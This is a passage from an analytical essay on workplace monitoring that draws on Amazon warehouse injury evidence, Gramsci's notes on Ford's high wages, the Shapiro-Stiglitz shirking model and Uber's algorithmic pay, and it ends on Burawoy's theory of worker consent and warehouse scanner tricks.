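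*Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move* (2024) reports a survey of more than 3,500 workers in Canada. Those who felt that their employer was watching them reported more stress and pressure and less autonomy. This too is a correlation, and the survey measured perceived surveillance, which may differ from actual surveillance.

### Feeling like a number

Some of the harm may come from what monitoring implies about the worker. In *Watched but Not Seen*, Jansen, Noorda and colleagues (2026) studied what they call misrecognition, the feeling that others do not see one's value as a person. They used survey data from 2018 and 2020 on 3,089 employees in the Netherlands. Respondents said whether their attendance, activity, performance and compliance with rules were monitored, and whether by a device, a supervisor or somebody else. They also rated statements, for example that their supervisor cared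 only about performance and not about the opinions of people like them.

Misrecognition at work was 0.047 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each additional aspect of work that a device monitored. A worker monitored by devices in all four aspects would therefore score about 0.19 points higher than an otherwise similar worker whom no device monitored. Monitoring by a supervisor had no statistically significant link with misrecognition. Jansen and colleagues conclude that employees accept supervisors' monitoring as a normal part of a job, whereas they may take monitoring by a device as a sign that their work is not worth a manager's time.

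The contrast between devices and supervisors is less certain than it sounds, because the figure for supervisors was 0.016 and the gap between the two figures is not large compared with their margins of error. The study also compares monitoring with imprisonment, and its main example, the call-centre company Teleperformance, is severe. Teleperformance has used webcams to check on people working at home, with a photo sent to the manager if someone left the desk or stopped typing. In the survey, devices monitored an average of about half of one aspect of a Dutch employee's job. The effect found among these workers neither confirms nor refutes what Jansen and colleagues say about Teleperformance.

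Who reads the record may also matter. *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a notice from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), describes a study in which Mauren Wolff, Cornelia Niessen and others asked 886 people to respond to imagined workplaces. People felt more anxious about being judged, and thought the system invaded their privacy more, if managers had access to the data. So workers may feel insulted that a machine has replaced the manager's attention, and still be frightened because the manager can look at its records later. An imagined job is only a rough guide to a real one, but an employer could act on this finding cheaply by letting workers see their own figures and not showing them to managers.

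### Speed and injury at Amazon

The most detailed and most disputed evidence on injuries comes from Amazon's warehouses. Staff working for Senator Bernie Sanders wrote the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) after interviewing 135 workers and obtaining 285 documents from the company. They calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. In each of the past seven years, its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in other companies' warehouses. The first gap is smaller because Amazon employs so many of the industry's workers that its own injuries raise the average.

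Amazon replied that it should be compared with employers of over 1,000 people, because the buildings it classes as warehouses have 1,400 employees on average, but it didn't give the result of that comparison. It did report that its courier and delivery operations had 6.3 recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) per 100 full-time workers in 2023, against an industry average of 9.7. Amazon also reported that between 2019 and 2023 its overall rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28 per cent, and its rate of injuries that made people miss at least a day of work fell by 75 per cent.

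Amazon argues that speed does not cause injuries, because injuries fell over the same years that deliveries became faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to moving goods closer to customers, which has nothing to do with how fast workers pick, so delivery times can't show whether the pace inside the building hurts people. The fall in injuries is still good news, although the rate could still be higher than at other companies. Lost days fell more steeply than injuries, which could mean that injuries became milder or that more injured people went back to work on lighter duties.

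The committee's most important evidence comes from inside Amazon. In 2020 a company team called Project Soteria examined 42 possible influences on injuries and found that the rate of work was among those most strongly associated with them. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for slowness. The team attributed this to stress and the fear of dismissal. Alternatively, some workers may have been slow because an injury was already developing and causing them pain.

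These documents also show that, for jobs such as picking and packing, Amazon ranked workers by the number of items they processed and automatically sent written warnings to the slowest 5 per cent. It cut this to 3 per cent in October 2020 and later went back to 5. This is a relative target, much like the one in the example of the ten pickers, though in October 2020 a worker also had to be below half the expected rate to get a warning. Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because they reflect what the team at a site achieves in a given week. But a pace that most people can keep up for a week may still injure some of them over a year.

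The pandemic provided a rough experiment when Amazon stopped monitoring workers' rates in early March 2020, some months before the date in Make the Road New York's leaflet. Two weeks later it paused the warnings, and it allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. Idle time rose, which suggests that monitoring backed by discipline does make people work faster, whatever the psychologists' studies found on average. Injuries fell, and the Soteria team attributed part of the fall to the pause in warnings. Much else changed in warehouses that spring, so the evidence is only suggestive. The team asked to keep the pause while it continued its research, but Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ideas that would not reduce productivity or delay deliveries.

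Soteria also estimated that every 15 extra hours of available time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 per cent. Rest probably explains some of this, but a worker with leave to spare can also go home with a sore back and never report it. The Center for Urban Economic Development's *Pain Points*, a 2023 survey by Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago, covered 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers. Fortune (2023) reports that 69 per cent had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion, and 34 per cent had done so at least three times. In the same survey, 41 per cent said that they had been injured while working at an Amazon warehouse. People in pain may have been keener to answer the online survey. Its injury figure covers a worker's whole time at Amazon, so it can't be compared with the official yearly rates.

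In a trial at an Amazon warehouse in Washington state from April to June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and tendons) fell by half. The picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour at first, but by the end it was higher than before the trial. The trial covered only one building for three months, and the committee found no sign that Amazon made the scheme permanent, although the company has said that it uses some form of job rotation. If the result is right, the repetition that Gramsci thought would free a worker's mind also damages her body, and she is safer when she changes tasks. Gramsci worried about exhaustion elsewhere in these notes, but in this one he treats the repeated gesture as harmless once the worker has learned it.

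Amazon says that it never used Soteria and that its own economists found the analysis flawed. A second internal team had reviewed the work and suggested that injuries came from workers' "frailty". The two explanations overlap, because whether somebody is too frail for a job depends on how fast she has to do it, as it did in Taylor's pig-iron gang. Amazon also points out that a judge in Washington state heard six weeks of testimony, threw out the state's citations against the company and ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal. This is a serious point in Amazon's favour, though a failure to prove a hazard in one case doesn't establish that the pace is safe. Amazon gave the committee few of its internal studies, so outsiders can't check which of its two teams was right.

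### When monitoring protects workers

The software that directs warehouse workers can apparently also reduce the physical strain on them, if somebody designs it to. Amazon says that its algorithms now direct workers to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height where possible, and that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5 per cent on average and on the shoulder by 7 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and they measure force rather than injuries.

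GAO reviewed 122 studies of digital surveillance, 36 of which dealt with physical health and safety. Thirteen found that surveillance can lower the risk of injury, and four found that it raised the risk. The studies looked at different things, so these counts don't show that surveillance makes work safer overall. One of the favourable studies concerned wristbands that detect unsafe movements by construction workers. But the people GAO interviewed about higher risks talked mainly about employers who track productivity and push workers to speed up, for example by giving delivery drivers time limits that ignore traffic.

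Scientific American describes an Australian mining company that gave workers headbands to track their brainwaves and reduced accidents caused by fatigue to almost zero. It also cites a 2020 study of truck drivers whose hours were electronically monitored to keep them within the legal limit. The drivers were less likely to exceed the limit but more likely to crash, perhaps because they were hurrying to finish the same trips within the legal hours.

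## High wages, turnover and the cost of watching

Workers can leave a job that exhausts them, so an employer who wants to keep them has to offer them something. Gramsci's note "High Wages" discusses what Ford offered and how long the offer could last. He begins by calling high wages "a transitory form of remuneration".

### Gramsci's explanation of Ford's wages

Gramsci thought employers had to combine coercion with persuasion to make workers adapt to the new methods. Many people in Europe, and even more in Japan, thought social compulsion alone was enough, a view he called a prejudice. He attributed its popularity to the unemployment that followed the war, and he expected it to damage workers' bodies and minds. Employers could persuade workers by paying enough for a standard of living that restored the strength they lost at work. In another note, Gramsci adds that high wages also help employers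 select and keep workers who suit the new system.

American employers could afford high wages only as long as they had a monopoly on the new methods. Gramsci expected high wages to disappear once other firms had copied the methods and unemployment kept workers in their jobs, and he pointed to cheap Japanese goods as an early sign of the copying. Even in the good years, he noted, only a "labour aristocracy" of American workers received high wages.

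He then asked what "high" meant. Ford's wages might be high by American standards and still be low for the effort his workers put in. Lacking research on this, he looked for indirect evidence in Ford's turnover, the share of the workforce that leaves in a year. He believed it was extremely high, and wondered why a man would leave Ford for a lower wage. He concluded that an hour at Ford's took more out of a worker than an hour elsewhere, and that the extra money did not make up for it. Ford's industry needed a new kind of "qualification" in its workers, which other industries did not yet require.

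The last part of the note is about firms that had not adopted Ford's system but also paid well to keep a skilled team together. Such a team knows small tricks of the trade, each trivial in itself but very valuable when repeated countless times. Gramsci's example is the docks, where busy seasons alternate with dead ones. The employer needs some skilled men who are always available, and these men form a kind of closed shop, with high wages and privileges, opposed to the mass of casual labourers.

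Restoring workers' strength and keeping trained workers are separate reasons to pay well. If a job is exhausting but anyone can learn it in a morning, the employer needs to pay enough for a worker to recover only if he wants the same person back next week.

### What happened to Ford's turnover

*Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) gives the turnover figures that Gramsci lacked. Ford's five-dollar day began in January 1914.

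| Year | Average workforce | Workers who left | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 13,623 | 50,448 | 370% |
| 1914 | 12,115 | 6,508 | 54% |
| 1915 | 18,028 | 2,931 | 16% |

The 1913 figure fits Gramsci's description. Turnover of 200 per cent was common in Detroit, so Ford's was high even for that city. About 7,300 men left in March 1913, and 71 per cent of them gave no notice but were counted as having quit after missing five working days in a row. On an average day a tenth of the workforce was absent. The economist Sumner Slichter thought these men needed a break from the factory and, having no formal holidays, took one by staying away.

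But all this happened before Ford doubled his wages. Afterwards most men stayed, and absenteeism fell from 10 per cent in October 1913 to 2.5 per cent a year later. Gramsci argued that workers' leaving shows a wage is too low for the effort. By that reasoning, five dollars seems to have been enough. Perhaps he had read about the instability of 1913 and assumed it was permanent. Turnover may also have risen again in the 1920s, which these figures do not cover.

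The wage was only one cause of the fall in turnover. In October 1913 Ford had already raised pay by 15 per cent and stopped foremen from dismissing men as they pleased. Turnover dropped that month, though it seems to have risen sharply again in November and December. A recession then reached Detroit, and Raff and Summers cite an estimate that it could explain up to half of the fall between 1913 and 1914. Still, jobs at Ford were in great demand. In January 1914 about 12,000 men gathered at the plant in a blizzard, and the police turned a fire hose on them.

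Charles Madison, a skilled mechanic, is the sort of worker Gramsci had in mind. He left the carmaker Dodge for Ford but went back because a day's work at Ford left him too tired to read seriously or go to a play. Raff and Summers consider him unusual, partly because Dodge was glad to have a man with his skills. Another Ford worker, Leslie McDonnell, recalled that one would almost have needed a rifle to separate the average employee from the payroll.

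Gramsci's other reason for high wages, keeping trained people, explains even less of Ford's decision. Raff and Summers put the cost of replacing a man at $30, or about a week's pay. Allowing for the recession, the chance that a worker would leave on a given day fell by about 0.52 percentage points. That saved the company 0.0052 × $30, or 16 cents, per man per day, which was only about 6 per cent of what the higher pay cost. The saving was small because most jobs were simple. A Yale engineering student who worked at the plant reported that a man could master the movements in five to ten minutes. Raff and Summers allow that turnover caused other problems, such as not knowing each morning how many men would come. The special qualification of Ford's workers, if they had one, was probably the ability to stand the pace.

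The company gained far more from extra effort. The personnel manager, John R. Lee, reckoned that the plan raised wages by 105 per cent but labour costs by only 35 per cent, which means that output per worker rose by about half. A production foreman named Klann remembered managers asking for twice the work for twice the wages. On the assembly lines, he said, they "just simply turned up the speed". New machinery and methods arrived in the same period, so higher wages cannot explain the whole increase. Klann's account supports the connection Gramsci made between high wages and intense work, although at Ford's the raise came before the extra speed.

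Gramsci was right that Ford had a near-monopoly. In 1913 the Model T had 96 per cent of the market for cars costing $600 or less, and over the previous five years the company's annual profits had averaged 118 per cent of its tangible assets. His prediction that high wages would disappear did not come true, at least at first. Other carmakers adopted both Ford's methods and his wage policy, and in 1928 wages in the industry were still almost 40 per cent higher than in the rest of manufacturing. Gramsci could have replied that the methods had not yet spread far enough, and that mass unemployment came only after 1929.

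Inflation can also erode high wages, which Gramsci does not discuss. On the price index that Raff and Summers use, prices rose by 87 per cent between 1914 and 1919, so five dollars in 1919 bought only as much as $2.67 had when Ford announced the five-dollar wage.

### Paying workers not to shirk

Economists' efficiency-wage theories explain high wages without relying on tiredness or training. In these theories, a firm can increase its profits by paying more than it needs to fill its jobs. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) proposed a version in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* in which the employer cannot watch everyone all the time. A worker who could get an equally good job the day after his dismissal would lose nothing by being dismissed, so he would shirk. The employer therefore pays enough to make the job worth keeping.

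The model uses these quantities, measured here in years and thousands of dollars:

- w is the wage.
- e is what the effort of working properly costs the worker, expressed in money.
- q is the rate at which the employer detects shirking. The employer takes 1/q years on average to catch a shirker.
- b is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, such as a move to another city.
- r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future.
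- V is the lifetime value to him of being unemployed, including his chance of finding new work, so rV is that value as a yearly income.

Let J be the lifetime value of having the job and working properly. Shirking saves the worker e a year but exposes him to a risk q of losing the difference between J and V. He will work properly if

q(J − V) ≥ e

A worker who does so gains w − e a year, gives up rV, and may lose the job anyway at rate b. The advantage of having the job is therefore

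J − V = (w − e − rV)/(r + b)

Putting the two together gives the wage the employer must pay:

w ≥ rV + e + e(r + b)/q

The worker needs rV to match what he could get elsewhere and e to compensate him for his effort. The last term is the premium that makes him worse off if he is dismissed, and it is the only part that depends on monitoring. The table below starts from rV = 10, e = 5, r = 0.05 and b = 0.15. The first two rows apply the formula directly, and each of the others changes one more assumption.

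| Case | Calculation | Wage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor monitoring, q = 0.5 | 10 + 5 + 5 × 0.20 ÷ 0.5 | 17.0 |
| Good monitoring, q = 5 | 10 + 5 + 5 × 0.20 ÷ 5 | 15.2 |
| Good monitoring, harder work (e = 7) | 10 + 7 + 7 × 0.20 ÷ 5 | 17.3 |
| Poor monitoring, high turnover (b = 1.5) | 10 + 5 + 5 × 1.55 ÷ 0.5 | 30.5 |
| Good monitoring, high turnover (b = 1.5) | 10 + 5 + 5 × 1.55 ÷ 5 | 16.6 |
| Good monitoring, one wrongful dismissal a year | 10 + 5 + 5 × 1.20 ÷ 4 | 16.5 |

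An employer with poor monitoring takes two years on average to catch a shirker and has to pay a wage of 17. Software that catches a shirker in about ten weeks cuts the wage to 15.2. Even perfect monitoring could not push it below 15, because nobody would take the job for less.

This assumes that the employer uses the software only to catch people who do less than before. If he uses it to demand 40 per cent more effort, the wage rises to 17.3, slightly more than he paid when he could hardly monitor anyone. This is Gramsci's point about the intensity of work, in the model's terms. The wage rises only if workers have somewhere else to go; otherwise the employer can demand the extra effort without paying for it.

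High turnover makes monitoring much more valuable. The threat of dismissal means little to someone who expects to leave in eight months, so an employer who cannot monitor her would have to pay a very large wage premium. With a turnover rate of 1.5, better monitoring lowers the necessary wage by about 14, whereas in the original example it lowers it by 1.8.

Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that the employer never dismisses a diligent worker for shirking. In an Amazon warehouse, though, a stopped conveyor can look like idleness, and a relative target leaves somebody at the bottom however hard everyone works. If an employer wrongly dismisses diligent workers at a rate f, working hard protects a worker less, and the last term of the formula becomes e(r + b + f)/(q − f). In the table, with f = 1, these mistakes cancel most of the saving from better monitoring.

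All these figures hold V fixed, which is reasonable for one employer but not for a whole economy. In the full model, the wage also depends on unemployment. When few people are out of work, a dismissed worker soon finds another job, so employers have to pay more to make dismissal a deterrent. If every firm improves its monitoring, wages and unemployment both fall. Shapiro and Stiglitz also show that, under certain assumptions, firms monitor more than would be best for society, because each ignores how its hiring affects discipline at the others.

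About fifty years earlier, Gramsci had reached a similar conclusion, that the fear of unemployment eventually does what high wages did before. But his reasons for high wages could hold even under perfect monitoring, because monitoring doesn't relieve workers' physical strain or make a skilled team cheaper to replace. If an employer improves his monitoring and changes nothing else about the job, the shirking model predicts lower wages, whereas Gramsci's account gives no reason to expect any change.

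### Ford's supervisors and Amazon's pickers

Ford's case does not fit the shirking model neatly. A moving line makes a slow or absent worker easy to notice, so the wage premium should have fallen. Yet Ford doubled wages and, between 1913 and 1915, greatly increased the ratio of supervisors to workers. Raff and Summers suggest that shirking had become more expensive as each man's work came to depend on everyone else's. That would give an employer reason to spend more on both wages and supervision.

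Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, later judged efficiency-wage theories an implausible explanation. He argued that Ford shared profits with his workers to keep them from acting together against him. If he was right, the five-dollar wage was close to what Gramsci meant by persuasion, though workers have more power in Raff's account than in Gramsci's note. Pickers and app drivers might get less because they have less of this power. A few men could stop Ford's whole line, whereas other Uber drivers keep working when one logs off.

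Amazon's warehouses combine close monitoring with high turnover. Jodi Kantor, Karen Weise and Grace Ashford reported in the New York Times in June 2021 that, before the pandemic, the company was losing about 3 per cent of its hourly workers every week, or roughly 150 per cent a year. Amazon had raised its minimum pay in the United States to $15 an hour in November 2018, more than twice the federal minimum. Its workers still left in great numbers, unlike Ford's after 1914, but $15 was a much smaller improvement on what other local employers paid than Ford's wage had been.

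Gramsci would have taken this turnover as a sign that the wage did not restore the strength the work used up. Warehouse workers' reports of pain and exhaustion are consistent with that. But an employer that hires extra workers for Christmas and dismisses slow ones also creates turnover, so the figure alone cannot show why people leave.

Amazon may not have wanted its pickers to stay in any case. David Niekerk, who had built the warehouses' human resources operation, told the newspaper that the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not want hourly workers to remain for long because he believed they became less eager over time. Guaranteed pay rises stopped after three years. The dock employer, by contrast, had a policy of keeping a permanent team. The shirking model fits Amazon better, because with turnover of 150 per cent, a large premium for loyalty would be wasted and monitoring would be cheap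 by comparison.

None of this isolates the effect of monitoring on wages. Amazon needed many of its scans to track stock, and it raised its minimum pay while politicians and campaigners were pressing it to. Psychologists' meta-analyses of monitoring covered satisfaction, stress and performance, but not pay. A good test would follow wages in similar warehouses before and after some of them began timing their workers, and record whether the pace of work also changed.

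### A different wage for each driver

Ford announced one wage for thousands of men, and Shapiro and Stiglitz's model also has a single wage for identical workers. An app can offer each worker a different amount for every job. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) named this practice after price discrimination, in which a shop charges each customer as much as they are willing to pay. *The House Always Wins*, Dubal's summary of the argument for the LPE Project, describes the practice as using detailed data to produce pay that is unpredictable, variable and personalised. Dubal, a law professor, based the argument on several years of research among on-demand workers who were organising.

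The formula shows what an employer could gain from knowing each worker's alternatives. If two workers are alike except that one has better alternatives, with rV of 13 rather than 10, they need wages of 18.2 and 15.2 under good monitoring. An employer who has to pay everyone the same must offer 18.2 to hire both. If he can tell them apart, he can pay the worker with worse alternatives 3 less for the same work. To do this, he needs to know what each will accept, which a driver's history of accepted and refused offers may show. He does not need to watch how hard either of them works, and a company that pays drivers per completed trip has little reason to worry about shirking anyway.

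Drivers have compared their apps to see whether they are offered different pay for the same work. WFDD (2023), an American public radio station, reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber’s Black Box Fare System* reports that other drivers put their phones side by side and saw different pay for the same ride. These experiments are good evidence that offers differ, but they cannot show why. Uber told Michigan Public (2023) that it does not personalise fares to individual drivers or consider their acceptance rate, earnings or previous trips. It does pay drivers of electric cars an extra dollar a ride. Lyft called Dubal's paper biased and said it relied on cherry-picked data.

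The most detailed evidence comes from Britain. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, who used data-protection law to obtain their records from Uber. The company had based fares on time and distance and kept a fixed share, most recently 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London and then in the rest of the country. It now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and factors it does not disclose.

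Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 14 per cent, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, counting all the time drivers were logged in and available. Uber leaves out the time spent waiting for a request, and on that measure pay fell only 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91. Drivers therefore seem to have earned money during about 60 per cent of their time before the change and 53 per cent afterwards, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. One driver told Binns and colleagues that it costs Uber nothing to have everyone on the road at once, however little work there is. In Gramsci's terms, these drivers resemble the casual dockers rather than the permanent team, except that the company can call on them at any hour without paying them to wait.

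Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger drop than in the whole sample, but by their own figures it is smaller.

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, as the company says, but the share now varied widely between trips. On some trips Uber took over half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It took the largest shares from expensive trips, so it could earn more without raising the average percentage. The amount Uber kept per hour of a driver's work, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24.

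Drivers also complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. Binns and colleagues tested this with statistical models, scoring predictions so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on those of 2023. They conclude that the change made drivers' accumulated knowledge less useful. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, so some of the failure may lie in the models or the data rather than the new prices. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 well, so drivers might learn the new system if Uber leaves it unchanged for long enough.

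The study cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as the number of drivers competing for work. Its volunteers may also have had more complaints about Uber than most drivers. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026) tests cause more directly by comparing drivers in American markets where Uber had switched to algorithmic pay with drivers in markets where it had not. This was possible because Uber made the switch at different times in different markets in 2022. The paper is preliminary, and its estimate of the average loss in pay is less certain than its finding that differences between drivers widened.

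| After the change | UK, Binns and colleagues | US, Kala |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Lower per hour | Lower per trip |
| Differences between drivers | Wider | Wider |
| Waiting between trips | Longer | Shorter |
| Passengers' fares | Higher | Lower |
| Drivers who accept more offers | Slightly more likely to keep up their pay | Lost more |

Both studies show that drivers' pay became more unequal, the finding that matters most for Dubal's argument. Their results on waiting time differ, which affects how to interpret the loss of pay. If American drivers earned less on each trip but waited less for the next one, their hourly earnings may have fallen less than the per-trip figure suggests.

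Kala interprets the larger loss among drivers who seldom refuse as a sign that the algorithm learns how little each driver will accept. This would contradict Uber's statement that it ignores acceptance rates. But drivers see the pay before they accept under the new system, which Uber introduced as "upfront pricing". Choosy drivers could therefore raise their average pay relative to everyone else's by turning down the worst offers, even if Uber offered all drivers the same amounts. Researchers would need data on refused offers as well as completed trips to separate the two explanations. In Britain, drivers who accepted more offers did slightly better, which is evidence against the idea that accepting more offers always lowers a driver's pay.

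A court may now examine the system. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The group claims that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. Binns and colleagues' results cannot support that figure on their own, because dynamic pricing did not reach London until 2023. They also did their research in partnership with Worker Info Exchange, so the study and the lawsuit are not entirely independent. Booth (2026), in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, reports that the drivers also accuse Uber of breaking privacy law.

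The practice may be spreading to ordinary employers. *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data* (Sheera, 2026) cites a report by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, which found that American software vendors were selling other sectors similar ways of setting pay.

Ford's five-dollar day could persuade people because everyone knew about it. Men came to Detroit for the money, and those who earned it could see that they made more than their neighbours. An Uber driver who gets a good offer cannot tell whether it is better than what other drivers are offered. Personalised pay may get a trip driven at the lowest price any driver will accept, but it is poorly suited to winning the general consent that Gramsci thought high wages were meant to secure.

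## Why workers go along with the targets, and when they resist

Unusually good pay gave Ford's men a reason to put up with the assembly line. Amazon's pickers earn little more than other local employers pay, and Uber's drivers cannot tell whether an offer is good, yet most of them follow the software's instructions most of the time. Gramsci thought American employers had organised work in a way that itself won workers' consent, and later writers have built very different theories on that idea.

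### What comes out of the factory

Gramsci wrote that hegemony is born "dalla fabbrica", from the factory (quoted in Finelli, 2025, *La memoria del futuro di Antonio Gramsci*). The English translation has "born in the factory", but the Italian makes the factory the source of consent as well as the place where it appears. In Italy, by Gramsci's account, priests, lawyers and other educated people did much to reconcile the poor to the existing order. American employers needed few such intermediaries, because they broke the territorial unions and won workers over with wages, benefits and propaganda.

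Gramsci says they also replaced the half-destroyed free unions with separate workers' organisations, each confined to one factory and cut off from the others. In Italy, by contrast, the workers themselves had wanted to make the factory the centre of union organisation, and their opponents crushed even cautious attempts. So organising inside a factory could help either side, presumably depending largely on whether workers in one plant could join up with workers in the next.

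Gramsci thought the fundamental question of hegemony had not yet been posed in America, because the unions there were defending the privileges of skilled crafts against employers who wanted a free hand. He compared this fight to those of eighteenth-century Europe. Neither side was arguing about who should lead the new industrial society. He also assumed that people would resist when employers had to "manipulate" them for new purposes.

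The philosopher Finelli goes much further than Gramsci. Gramsci usually gives intellectuals the job of presenting one class's interests as everybody's. Finelli argues that Gramsci reverses his own theory in these notes, where capital produces culture directly, in the same process that produces goods. Employers had previously treated workers as outsiders who worked for a bare living. Fordism brought them into the market as consumers, with morals and manners suited to that role. Finelli thinks digital work continues this. Software directs, divides and measures the work, while the worker leaves its meaning to the program and concentrates on responding quickly. Companies also use the worker's responses as data to build more software.

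A picker who speeds up whenever the number on her screen drops fits this description rather well. But Finelli offers no evidence from workplaces, and he plays down the propaganda on Gramsci's own list. If work produced the right culture automatically, Ford would not have needed a Sociological Department, and it would be hard to explain why warehouse workers put so much ingenuity into fooling their scanners.

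### Making out

According to New Left Review, Gramsci's sentence inspired the sociologist Michael Burawoy (1947–2025) to look for consent at the point of production. Gramsci had mostly looked for it in civil society (churches, schools, newspapers and associations), and the French philosopher Louis Althusser in state institutions. Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) drew on his own time working in an American factory that the sociologist Donald Roy had studied thirty years earlier.

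The operators there worked on piece rates. Managers set a number of pieces as 100 per cent and paid extra for anything above it. Each operator chose his own target according to the machine, the job and his experience. Some were content with 125 per cent, while others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140, which everybody recognised as the ceiling. The operators called hitting the target "making out".

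Suppose the standard for a job is 20 pieces an hour, or 160 in an eight-hour shift. A man aiming for 125 per cent needs 200 pieces, and the ceiling is 224. If he has made 120 by the middle of the shift, he is on course for 240 and can slow down. If he has made 90, he needs 110 in the second half. Either way, he has something to calculate all day and feels the result depends on him.

Foremen helped the men meet their targets. Workers disciplined anyone who exceeded the output ceiling, probably because they feared that managers would raise the standard. They also competed for the machines on which the targets were easiest to meet.

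Burawoy argued that people cannot play a game and question its rules at the same time. A man working out how to reach 200 is not asking why the standard is 160, or who profits from the extra 40. If he is angry, it is often with the colleague who got the better machine. Burawoy himself was a Marxist who believed that the game furthered his own exploitation, and he still became absorbed in it. Nobody forced him to work hard, and he didn't think the extra money explained why he did.

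This is a good account of how a factory can get hard work out of people without much open force. It is weaker evidence of what the other workers believed, because a man can enjoy beating his target and still vote for a strike. Burawoy also thought that workers lose interest in a game when its outcome becomes too uncertain. Casas Gonzalez (2025) observed the opposite at a German electronics manufacturer between 2017 and 2019. Workers there sensed that the outcome was far too uncertain, but they still tried very hard to meet unworkable targets and even organised informally to do so.

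### When the employer can leave

Burawoy's operators had protections that many workers later lost. In *The Politics of Production* (1985), he called the new arrangement hegemonic despotism. Under the older despotism of the early factories, each worker feared his own dismissal, but now a whole workforce consents to worse pay or conditions for fear of losing their jobs, because the employer might move production elsewhere. The geographer Jamie Peck, writing about welfare reform in Canada, quotes Burawoy's explanation, "collective labor's vulnerability to capitalism's national and international mobility", and connects it with a wider effort to enforce labour discipline.

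In 2012 Burawoy admitted that when he wrote *Manufacturing Consent* he had not anticipated the political attack on unions that soon followed. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed striking air-traffic controllers and brought in non-union replacements.

The theory fits warehouses only in part. A company that promises next-day delivery has to keep its warehouses fairly close to its customers, so it can't credibly threaten to move them all abroad. But it can serve some customers from a neighbouring country. Amazon opened its first Polish warehouse in Poznań in 2014, and most of the parcels from Poland go to customers in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. German warehouse workers may well have concluded that Amazon could move some of their work to Poland. A delivery platform has no plant to close, but couriers still have reason to fear dismissal because it can shut their accounts.

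### Tricks with a scanner

Cheon and Erickson applied Burawoy's idea to Amazon's warehouses, where workers described many "tricks" for improving their figures or getting some rest.

| Trick | What the worker does | What she gains |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a bad route | Logs out, waits five minutes and logs in again | Probably a shorter route |
| "Virtual picking" | Prints the barcodes for the shelf and the item and scans them on the spot | A higher rate with less walking |
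| Stowing in bulk | Scans one of ten identical books ten times, then shelves them all together | A lower average time per item |
| "Pick and choose" | Picks a large batch of chocolate bars before the popcorn machines | Units in hand for the slow items |
| Holding back a scan | Leaves an item one scan short of finished until after her break | A slightly longer break |
| Borrowing a friend | Gets a neighbour to stow an item on her scanner | A few minutes away without time off task |

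Cheon and Erickson sort the workers' behaviour into three categories. In active consenting-resistance, a worker accepts the target and deceives the system in order to meet it, as in virtual picking. In passive consenting-resistance, she breaks a rule unnoticed but keeps up her rate. Their example is sitting on a sturdy box or a case of water at a workstation without a chair. In non-consenting resistance, she refuses to take part at all, for example by hiding in the restroom or clocking in from elsewhere with a false GPS location. Most of the tricks they heard about belong to the first category.

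The boundaries between these categories are not very firm. A worker who fakes her location is also breaking a rule and hoping nobody notices, and one might call that a game too. But the categories make it easier to see how often workers resist the software and accept its goal in the same act. The picker who prints her own barcodes, for example, escapes the computer's route for the sake of her rate.

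Some of the tricks that Cheon and Erickson report do not seem to serve management's interest in high productivity, though they say that most do. In Burawoy's factory, a man who made out had usually produced more parts. A picker who scans printed barcodes has produced more scans, but she may have taken no more items off the shelves, and if she miscounts, the stock records will be wrong. When a picker drops a bad route, the software gives the same route to somebody else, whose rate suffers. Where the slowest workers get warnings, that colleague could get one as a result.

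The rewards also differ. Burawoy's operators won extra pay, whereas a picker mostly avoids a warning and perhaps gains a few minutes' rest. She has good reasons to cheat even if she doesn't find it absorbing. Still, one stower described his method with obvious pride, and another worker said that tricks let people find their own way to do the work instead of following the machine. Their satisfaction seems close to what Burawoy described. The 16 people Cheon interviewed all came from online communities where workers swap such advice, so they probably enjoy tricks more than most workers do.

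### Games with hidden rules

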